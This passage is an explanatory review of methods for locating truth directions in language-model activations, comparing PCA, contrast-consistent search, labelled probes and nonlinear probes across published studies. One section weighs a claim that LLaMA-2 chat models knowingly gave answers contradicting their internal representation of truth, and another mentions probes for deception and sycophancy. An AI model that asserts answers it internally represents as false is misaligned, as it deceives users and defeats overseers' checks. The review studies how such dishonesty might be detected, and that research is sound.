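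PCA has more difficulty finding the truth direction as the split between "Yes" and "No" among the right answers becomes more uneven. If "Yes" is right for a share p of the questions and the truth part of the difference is 2 or −2, the variance of that part is 16p(1 − p). This is 4 for an even split, 1.44 when "Yes" is right 90% of the time, and 0.76 at 95%. An irrelevant feature with variance 1 would therefore have more variance than the truth part from some point between 90% and 95%. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes the same argument with diagrams, and notes that a researcher needs labels to guarantee an even split. In its experiments, which used contrast-consistent search rather than PCA, accuracy fell considerably on film reviews once the split reached 80 to 20, and on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another once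 it reached 90 to 10.

### Question-answering results

Zou and colleagues compared reading vectors with ordinary prompting on five multiple-choice benchmarks, using the LLaMA-2 base models and giving both methods the same number of example questions. Averaged over three model sizes and ten random samples of examples, reading vectors scored higher on all five benchmarks. The gain was 10.8 points on OpenbookQA (59.2% against 48.4%) and on RACE, a reading test (60.3% against 49.5%), but only 0.8 points on CommonsenseQA, where the largest model did better with ordinary prompting. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of samples can give much lower accuracy, when the first component captures "superficial features" that the chosen examples happen to contain.

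Zou and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 82% on six datasets with DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, against 69% for contrast-consistent search. PCA probably doesn't explain this gap. When Burns and colleagues tested the top principal component and contrast-consistent search on the same prompts and DeBERTa activations, the top component scored slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.5%. Zou and colleagues used their own templates and read the activation at the word naming the concept, but took the figures for contrast-consistent search from the earlier paper.

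Their best-known result is on the version of TruthfulQA where each question has one correct answer among several. The standard method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text. Zou and colleagues compared it with reading vectors from three sources: 50 questions from a science exam benchmark, five examples written by a LLaMA-2 model, and the six sample questions that accompany TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer. They also asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer. The table gives the accuracy of the LLaMA-2-Chat models, with the range over the three sources in the last column.

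| Model size | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

These models date from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest and don't indicate how accurate current models are. They still show that a direction found from as few as five examples, with five more used to choose its sign and layer, could nearly double the standard score on questions from a different source.

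### Were the models dishonest?

Zou and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the table, attributing the low standard scores largely to the models knowingly giving answers that departed from their internal concept of truth, which they called dishonesty. They added that larger models might be less honest, because standard accuracy did not rise with model size while the other two measures generally did.

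The ratings are evidence against the idea that the model was hiding what it believed, since such a model would have little reason to reveal its beliefs when asked for a rating. Zou and colleagues asked the model to describe the truthfulness of an answer with one of seven phrases, from "Very low" to "Very high". They gave the phrases evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 and averaged them, weighted by the model's probability for each phrase. This method uses only the model's output, yet it raised the 70-billion-parameter model from 29.9% under standard scoring to 59.2%. The best reading vectors, which use the activations, reached 69.8%, so changing the question closed 29.3 of the 39.9 points between them and standard scoring.

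Standard scoring can fail without any dishonesty, since a popular misconception may be very probable text, and an answer's wording and length also affect its probability. The reading vector comes from a template about truthfulness, so comparing it with standard scoring changes both the question and the place where the researcher looks for the answer. The rating is the fairer comparison because it is also about truthfulness.

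The reading vector outperformed the ratings by 7 to 11 points for the largest model, close to nothing for the middle one, and 23 to 27 points for the smallest. The result for the smallest model is the best evidence in the table that activations contained something the output did not. But that model may have been bad at using a seven-step scale, which would not be dishonesty. Showing dishonesty would require cases where a model asserts an answer to a direct question while its activations indicate that the answer is false.

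### What else the top component can capture

Since PCA responds to any large source of variation, its first component may reflect the final word, topic or template of the text. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026), which studies directions for correct and incorrect computer programs, lists length and formatting as other possible sources. If one of these dominates, correctness lies along a later component, and keeping only the first discards it. In the paper's comparisons, the difference in means, which uses labels, generally did better than PCA.

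A researcher can first check the eigenvalues. If the largest two are nearly equal, a slightly different sample could swap their order, so there is no particular reason to treat the first component as the concept's direction. In an early study of gender in word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) ran PCA on the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he". The first component explained much more of the variance than any other, whereas no component stood out for ten random vectors. This shows that the differences share a direction, but does not establish what the direction represents.

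Plotting the scores gives more information about what a component means. A few labels are enough to show whether true and false texts separate along it, which is how Im and Li discovered the failure described above. Colouring the same plot by final word, template or topic shows whether one of these explains the scores better. Reading the texts at each end can reveal features that nobody thought to label. In statements such as "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one", Marks and Tegmark found that one axis of variation seemed to track the absolute difference between the two numbers. They also suggest plotting a varied dataset along the components of a simpler one. Statements about companies separate better by truth along components taken from statements about cities than along their own top components, which had therefore missed a truth-related direction.

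Comparing PCA with a labelled probe on the same activations can also reveal a direction that PCA missed, as the case of T0 illustrates. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Aggregate and conquer* for detecting false answers with Llama-3.1-8B. On a question-answering dataset, linear artificial tomography, which uses PCA, scored 77.3%, while a labelled linear probe scored 92.8% at its best layer. When they reused the same directions on a more general set of responses, the probe did worse, scoring 71.0% against 80.1% for linear artificial tomography. The probe had apparently also picked up something particular to its training data.

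Such tests are needed even when the pairs are closely matched. Ribeiro and colleagues made pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberately inserted bug, so correctness should be almost the only difference for PCA to find. On the larger of their two benchmarks, the first component distinguished the correct program from the altered one in 81.4% of new pairs. When used to pick the correct program from four independently written candidates, it succeeded only 20.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the smaller benchmark, the corresponding figures were 65.1% and 46.1%. The component from the larger benchmark had probably captured how an altered program differs from its original, which does not help in judging independently written programs.

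## How do methods that use labels find a direction?

PCA misses a truth direction when something else in the data varies more. A researcher who knows which statements are true can avoid this by directly comparing the activations of true and false statements. The usual methods are difference in means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, which can give quite different directions from the same activations.

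### The formulas

Difference in means needs only two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The direction θ points from false to true, so nobody has to choose its sign afterwards. Marks and Tegmark call a probe that scores activations along θ a mass-mean probe. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the model's own answers as labels, whether or not they are correct, because it studies the model's judgments. For a property with more than two values, *MAxBench* (2026) collects the differences between the class averages and keeps the main directions among them.

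Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the same vector by the inverse of a covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Σ is the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting μ₁ from each true statement's activation and μ₀ from each false one's. It therefore describes only the variation among statements with the same truth value. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where this variation is large. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements. On other data they use θ alone, since features unrelated to truth may vary differently there.

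Logistic regression fits a probability to each label. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

for an activation x, and chooses w and b to minimize the average of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones. No formula gives the answer, so a computer adjusts the weights step by step.

LDA and logistic regression coincide if the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, both classes have the same covariance matrix, and there is unlimited data. The logarithm of the odds that a statement is true is then

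(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant,

because the terms that are quadratic in x are the same for both classes and cancel. Logistic regression fits a function of exactly this form, so it finds the LDA direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove. If the variance is also the same in every direction, Σ⁻¹ only changes the length of the vector and all three methods agree. When a finite dataset can be separated perfectly, the weights in logistic regression grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

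### An example with an unrelated feature

Suppose an activation is the sum of two vectors. The first is (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. The second is a(1, 1), where a is the strength of an unrelated feature, such as how formal the wording is, and can be −2, 0 or 2.

| Statement | a | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
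| True | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| True | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| False | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| False | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| False | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so difference in means gives (2, 0), which points along the direction that encodes truth. But with a threshold of 0, this direction misclassifies two of the six statements, because the unrelated feature also moves activations along the first axis.

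For LDA, all four entries of Σ are 8/3 because the two entries of the activation rise and fall together within each class. Σ therefore has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which here reduces the off-diagonal entries by a fraction α. The direction is then proportional to (1, −(1 − α)). With α = 0.1, the direction is (1, −0.9). The true statements score 0.8, 1 and 1.2, and the false ones score −1.2, −1 and −0.8, so there are no errors. As α approaches 0, the direction approaches (1, −1). Logistic regression approaches the same direction because it leaves the widest gap between the true and false statements.

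The direction (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), so the unrelated feature cancels out of the score. The second entry of the activation has the same average for true and false statements and can't distinguish them on its own. The probe still gives it a weight as large as the first entry's, because it measures how much of the unrelated feature to subtract. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on brain recordings can likewise give large weights to measurements that contain none of the signal.

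### Reading and writing

In this made-up model, the best direction for reading truth therefore differs from the direction along which the model writes it, and steering along the reading direction has a side effect. Since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), adding (1, −1) to a false statement's activation changes the encoded truth value to true but also lowers a by 1. The probe can't detect this side effect because its score doesn't depend on a. Adding (2, 0) instead changes only the truth value.

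A formula from Haufe and colleagues recovers the writing direction from the reading direction w. It multiplies w by the covariance matrix of all the activations and divides by the variance of the scores. In the example, this turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0). For an LDA direction without shrinkage, the result always points along the difference in means. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the formula to identify the brain areas behind a decoder's decisions.

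But the difference in means is the writing direction only if the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups. If a averaged 1 higher among the true statements, the difference would be (3, 1), a mixture of truth and formality. Labels protect against features that merely vary a lot, but not against confounders, whose averages differ between the groups.

### Comparisons with PCA

In *AxBench*, the largest comparison of these methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept, then fitted every method to 144 examples per concept, half of them without the concept. The activations came from two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. They also steered the models along each direction and had another model rate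 the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe fitted by logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The methods that use labels detected concepts far better. Wu and colleagues ran PCA only on texts that contained the concept, which could have put it at a disadvantage, but they found no significant difference when they included the other texts. A more serious limitation is that most of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Counting words wouldn't show whether "The city of Paris is in Poland." is true, so these results may not apply to detecting truth.

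Labels also helped when researchers used them only to choose among directions that a sparse autoencoder had already learned. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns thousands of directions without labels, such that only a few are active at a time. Wu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.695 when they chose directions by their automatically written descriptions, and 0.917 when they chose with labelled examples. Choosing with labels did not improve steering. However, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used labels to select and describe the directions and got steering results close to those of LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning models.

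The table also shows that, in real models, the linear probe matched difference in means at detection but steered less than half as well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, but not for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). There, difference in means detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. However, they never steered with the difference-in-means direction that had detected best.

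*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the effects of two choices, which method to use and how to combine the activations of a passage's tokens into one. Across 17 concepts and three models, switching between difference in means and the method of Zou and colleagues changed AUROC by 0.15. The best way of combining tokens improved AUROC by only 0.016 over using the last token alone.

Code correctness is closer to factual truth, because it depends on more than which words appear. When Ribeiro and colleagues fitted directions to independently written programs, instead of pairs that differed in one inserted bug, difference in means did better than PCA. It picked the correct program from four 56.7% of the time on the larger benchmark and 52.8% on the smaller one, compared with about 48% on both for PCA. These figures are averages over four models and all their prompts and token positions. In one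 of the best settings, with a Qwen model and activations averaged over the whole program, difference in means reached 77.4% on the larger benchmark and PCA reached 65.7%. The advantage of difference in means was the only result about how to build a direction that held on both benchmarks. For example, averaging over the program was better on the larger benchmark, but reading the last token was better on the smaller one.

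### Is a linear probe enough?

All these methods look for a single direction. A small neural network trained on the same activations can also detect curved boundaries and combinations of features, so if it predicted the labels much better, a single direction would not capture all the relevant information in the activations.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found no such advantage. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters correct and incorrect answers from three datasets, including TruthfulQA. The average AUROC was 0.834 for difference in means, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. A network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of logistic regression for every model and dataset. The difference in means accounted for less than 3% of the total variance of the activations,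 which helps explain why PCA can fail to find it.

They also found that removing this direction reduced detection to chance (0.499), and took this as evidence that the direction is necessary. But this would happen with any data, because removing the difference in means makes the two classes' averages equal. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess when the averages are equal. In the two-feature example, removing (1, 0) leaves (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2) in both groups, even though (1, −1) had separated them perfectly.

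Lee, Seo and Lim limit their conclusion to answers supplied by a dataset. Their best probe scored 0.943 on those answers. In a small trial with answers that a Qwen model wrote itself, the direction found from the supplied answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing.

### Removing cues in the answer

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that models wrote themselves and found that non-linear probes did work better than linear ones. The study used three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and 20,000 training questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Each model answered every question 32 times, and a program labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

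A probe trained on such labels can do well by detecting something other than correctness, such as length if wrong answers tend to be longer. Bhandari and colleagues therefore added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right.

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
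| Wrong | False | Agrees |

The four classes are equally common, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word can predict the label by itself. The probe has to combine the word with information about the answer.

The non-linear probe was a network with three hidden layers. The table compares its AUROC with that of LDA, the best linear probe on TriviaQA. Without retraining the probes, Bhandari and colleagues also tested them on HaluEval, another set of questions, and on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people and things.

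| Model | TriviaQA: network / LDA | HaluEval: network / LDA | PopQA: network / LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.759 / 0.711 | 0.745 / 0.703 | 0.653 / 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.630 | 0.678 / 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.643 | 0.573 / 0.595 |

The network beat every linear probe except on PopQA with Qwen, where difference in means scored highest, at 0.672. The PopQA labels are less reliable because the models often asked for clarification and the program marked those replies as wrong.

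Poor estimation of the covariance matrix appears to explain only part of LDA's lower score. For the Llama model, this matrix contains 4.7 million distinct numbers. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, estimates from 20,000 examples would range from about 0.37 to 1.94, and inverting the matrix exaggerates the directions with the lowest estimates. Using all 1.22 million training examples instead of 20,000 raised LDA's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.557 to 0.610. Shrinkage then added at most 0.01, leaving most of the gap to the network's 0.687.

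Another explanation involves the labels. If a correct answer is +1 and a wrong one is −1, and "True" is +1 and "False" is −1, then the label is "agrees" when the product of the two numbers is +1 and "disagrees" when it is −1. If a model only stored the two numbers along separate directions, the two classes would have the same average, and a linear probe would fail even though correctness had its own direction. A network could compute the product from the two numbers. The linear probes' success suggests that the models partly compute the agreement themselves, and the network may do better because it finishes the calculation.

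The same ability weakens the protection against shortcuts. If short answers are usually correct, a network could predict the label by combining an answer's length with the added word, without detecting correctness. A linear probe can't do this unless the model has already combined the two. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing something like this, and so may still be open to confounders.

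Transfer to other datasets provides some evidence that the labelling helps anyway. They trained networks of the same design to predict correctness directly from the end of the answer, without an added word. On TriviaQA these did better than the four-class networks for Gemma (0.769 against 0.759) and Llama (0.752 against 0.687), but on the other two datasets the four-class networks did better in five of six comparisons. For Gemma on HaluEval, the four-class network scored 0.745 and the ordinary one 0.654. One would expect this if training on ordinary labels leads networks to rely on cues peculiar to TriviaQA. However, the two kinds of network also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. When the four-class networks were applied to the end of a TriviaQA answer without the added word, Gemma's still scored 0.703, but those for Llama and Qwen did no better than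 chance.

Finally, Bhandari and colleagues tested how many dimensions the network needed. They retrained it on only the leading directions of variation in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, varying how many they kept.

| Dimensions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not significant |
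| 2 | 0.585 | 0.604 | Not significant |

A few dozen dimensions were enough for most of the performance on TriviaQA and HaluEval, but PopQA needed between 128 and 256. Choosing the number of dimensions from TriviaQA alone would have discarded much of what the probe needed for obscure subjects. Correctness could still occupy a single direction, because the method ranks directions by their variance. A direction with little variance could be spread over many of the leading ones, and the network would need all of them to reconstruct it.

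## Can logical consistency replace labels?

Labeling requires someone who knows which statements are true, so people can't label questions they can't answer. If the labelers share a misconception, a probe may learn it. Burns and colleagues proposed relying on logic instead. "Yes" and "No" can't both be right answers to a clear question, so a direction that encodes truth should put the two texts of a contrast pair on opposite sides. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction with this property.

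### The method

The first step is to centre the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the final word no longer distinguishes them. A linear probe then converts each centred activation into a probability that the text is true, using the same formula as logistic regression. But whereas logistic regression chooses the weights and the constant to match labels, contrast-consistent search chooses them to minimize a loss that needs none. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

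consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
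| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Burns and colleagues trained probes from ten random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the probe's two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the second row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

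The first and last rows have the same loss even though they give opposite answers. Like PCA, the method can therefore sort questions into two groups but cannot determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues again used labels to settle this, so no result could fall below 50%. They also describe a way to do it without labels in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group containing the joined statement is then the false one, provided the model can evaluate such combinations.

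### The original results

The table shows the averages on ten datasets by model. The second column gives the model's own answers, adjusted so that each option comes up equally often.

| Model | Own answers | Contrast-consistent search | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
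| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 (trained on nine of the datasets) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

Most of the average gain of four points over the models' own answers comes from T5. Without T5, the gain would be under two points. The method was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

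Some results suggest that contrast-consistent search does more than recover what a model would answer. Burns and colleagues tested it on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the label in the middle of each prompt, so there was little reason for the output at the last token to contain the answer. On Amazon reviews, the method was right 93.7% of the time, while the best answers they could get from the output were right 71.6% of the time. A direction found on Amazon reviews also averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, so it had not merely learned which label was more common in the reviews.

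They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that telescopes work by "eye beams". This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix had little effect on the other five models. The result also depended on whether they read the activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, or its decoder, which writes the answer. The method's accuracy did not fall on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

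Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prefix was unusual, not because the model was imitating false answers. The test is evidence that activations can retain information when the output gets worse, but weak evidence that the method would work on a model that gives false answers on purpose.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

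Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself does not favour truth. Let h be any yes/no feature of the questions, with the value 1 or 0 for each question, and take a probe for which p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the loss gives

consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

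where the second line holds because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

For example, let h be 1 when a question mentions cats and 0 otherwise. For "Are cats reptiles?" the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. For "Are dogs mammals?" it gives "Yes" 0 and "No" 1. Both answers are wrong, but the loss is zero for both questions.

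Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any probe, replacing each probability p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions reverses the answers to those questions without changing the consistency loss. The confidence loss also stays the same after a small correction that makes it count closeness to 1 as well as closeness to 0. With this correction, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.02, and so do 0.1 and 0.8.

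These theorems show that suitable probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe can use only what the activations encode linearly. To detect cats in this way, it would need a direction that depends on both whether the question mentions cats and whether the text ends in "Yes". This is not much of a restriction on a small training set, because with a few hundred pairs and several thousand dimensions, some direction will generally fit any even split of the pairs, though it may not work on new ones. The theorems also don't show which of the possible probes training will find. Farquhar and colleagues say that this could depend on the prompt, the model and the optimization method, so it can only be determined by experiment.

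### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features to the prompts and checked whether the methods found those features instead of the right answer. They used T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They tested contrast-consistent search, the top-component method (PCA on the differences within each pair of texts) and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

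In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" in film-review prompts, contrast-consistent search, PCA and k-means all fell to about 50% accuracy on Chinchilla at telling good reviews from bad ones. PCA and k-means detected the random word instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results, but in many runs it detected the word with 100% accuracy. PCA and k-means still found the right answer on a dataset for classifying texts by topic, where the first principal component of the differences encoded the answer and the second encoded the random word.

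A more realistic version of the prompt describes Alice, an expert on film reviews, and adds "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gives her opinion of the review, chosen at random, and ends with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

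Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction these methods found might register only whether the two labels in the prompt, Alice's and the final one, are the same word, rather than what Alice believes. The direction could also reflect which word the model predicted, because the prompt contains good evidence that the final label will match hers.

In another experiment, Alice's opinion was implicit in the prompt's examples, where she gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the runs of contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla matched the answer Alice would give, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly matched the right answer. This result is the least secure because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could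 not reproduce it on three other models. They did find that an explicit opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than in the original experiments.

### How a random word becomes consistent

Laurito and colleagues explain how the random word can still affect the difference between a pair's activations, even though it is the same in both texts. They cite evidence that models represent combinations of two features along directions separate from those of the individual features. For example, one entry of the activation might be 3 when a text contains "positive" and "Banana" or "negative" and "Shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. Another entry might be 1 when the label is correct and −1 when it is wrong. Both entries average zero over the "positive" texts and over the "negative" texts, so centring changes neither. The table shows each entry's value for the "positive" text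 minus its value for the "negative" text.

| Review | Random word | Combination entry | Correctness entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Banana | 6 | 2 |
| Good | Shed | −6 | 2 |
| Bad | Banana | 6 | −2 |
| Bad | Shed | −6 | −2 |

PCA chooses the combination entry because its variance is 36, compared with 4 for the correctness entry. The sign of the combination entry gives the random word. Contrast-consistent search has the same problem. Both entries have opposite values in the two texts of a pair, so both are perfectly consistent, but the combination entry produces more confident probabilities when the weights are the same size.

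Correctness is itself a combination of the label and the reviewer's opinion. It has the same logical structure as the combination of the label and the random word, so requiring consistency cannot favour one over the other.

### Why PCA gives similar answers

Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. Agreement above this level doesn't prove that the two methods use the same direction, since two good methods might also fail on the same hard questions. However, Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis by Emmons, who suggested that most of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search comes from the contrast pairs, since PCA is almost as accurate.

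In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) give a more direct explanation. They trained probes with each part of the loss alone, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and five datasets on which the full method did well. Probes trained only for confidence averaged 81–100% accuracy, depending on the dataset, and those trained only for consistency averaged 60–70%. The consistency loss is therefore not enough on its own, even though it contains the logical idea behind the method. If all the scores along a direction are close to zero, both probabilities in each pair are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1, so the consistency loss is low whatever the direction encodes. The confidence loss excludes such directions and so pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, which PCA also finds.

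Consistency helps when an irrelevant feature varies more than truth. Schouten and Bloem compared PCA with contrast-consistent search at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, the two methods were equally accurate on statements about cities, comparisons of numbers and Amazon reviews. At the full stop, PCA's accuracy fell to 51–56%, while contrast-consistent search still reached 92–98%. The truth direction was now the second principal component for cities and reviews, and the fourth for comparisons.

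For example, let a and b be the centred scores of the two texts in a pair. Along an irrelevant direction, suppose a and b are unrelated and each has variance 9. Along the truth direction, suppose one is 2 and the other is −2 in every pair. The variance of a − b is then 18 along the irrelevant direction and 16 along the truth direction, so PCA returns the irrelevant one. Schouten and Bloem instead subtract the variances of a and b from the variance of a − b, which leaves −2 times the average of ab. This is 0 along the irrelevant direction and 8 along the truth direction.

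Finding the direction that maximizes this quantity is an eigenvector problem, so it has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. The new method matched the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on datasets where that search gave stable results. Where the search's accuracy varied from run to run, the new method's accuracy usually fell between the search's best and worst runs.

### Removing the distractions

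Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before looking for a direction. They averaged the two activations in each pair, sorted the averages into clusters, and centred and rescaled the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. In the example above, the combination and correctness entries cancel out of the averages, but any entry for the random word remains, so the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". In the "Banana" cluster, the combination entry is 3 in every "positive" text and −3 in every "negative" text, so centring removes it. Centring does not remove the correctness entry, because the cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

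The method could also remove the answer. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average can also encode whether the review is good. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, the correctness entry would be the same for all the "positive" texts in each cluster, and centring would erase it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the averages containing no information about the answer, and say that this seems to hold in practice.

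The table gives their results for Mistral-7B. The first two rows use film reviews, and the last three use a dataset of claims that includes many common misconceptions.

| Prompts | Consistency search: usual / clustered | Top component: usual / clustered | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% / 77% | 51% / 81% | 94% |
| Alice's explicit opinion | 56% / 77% | 68% / 69% | 85% |
| Claims, plain question | 66% / 65% | 66% / 66% | 81% |
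| Claims, told to read literally | 73% / 74% | 79% / 79% | 81% |
| Claims, answered by a careful professor | 76% / 76% | 79% / 79% | 81% |

Clustering helped most with the random words, although a large gap to the labelled probe remained. It did not reduce the effect of the prompt's wording. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, and argued that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt says to interpret questions literally. The labelled probe reached 81% with all three wordings, so the information was equally available each time. This counts against the objection that a plain prompt, unlike a careful one, may not lead the model to work out whether a claim is true. The wording apparently changed how much the information stood out from everything else in the activations.

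*Improving Preference Extraction* reports a related difference between layers, in experiments on judging which of two chatbot answers is better.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) tested probes trained with and without labels on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Both kinds did worse in the first half of the layers than in the second, but the accuracy of the probes trained without labels changed abruptly at some layer. This layer came earlier in the larger models of each family. A possible explanation is that probes trained with labels can detect a property in earlier layers, before it stands out enough to be found without them.

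### What unsupervised methods can still claim

These methods can find an accurate truth direction when the contrast pairs differ in little besides truth. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, contrast-consistent search reached 99% accuracy on statements about cities and 93% on Amazon reviews without training labels. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, its accuracy averaged 59% on activations at the answer word and 48% on those at the full stop.

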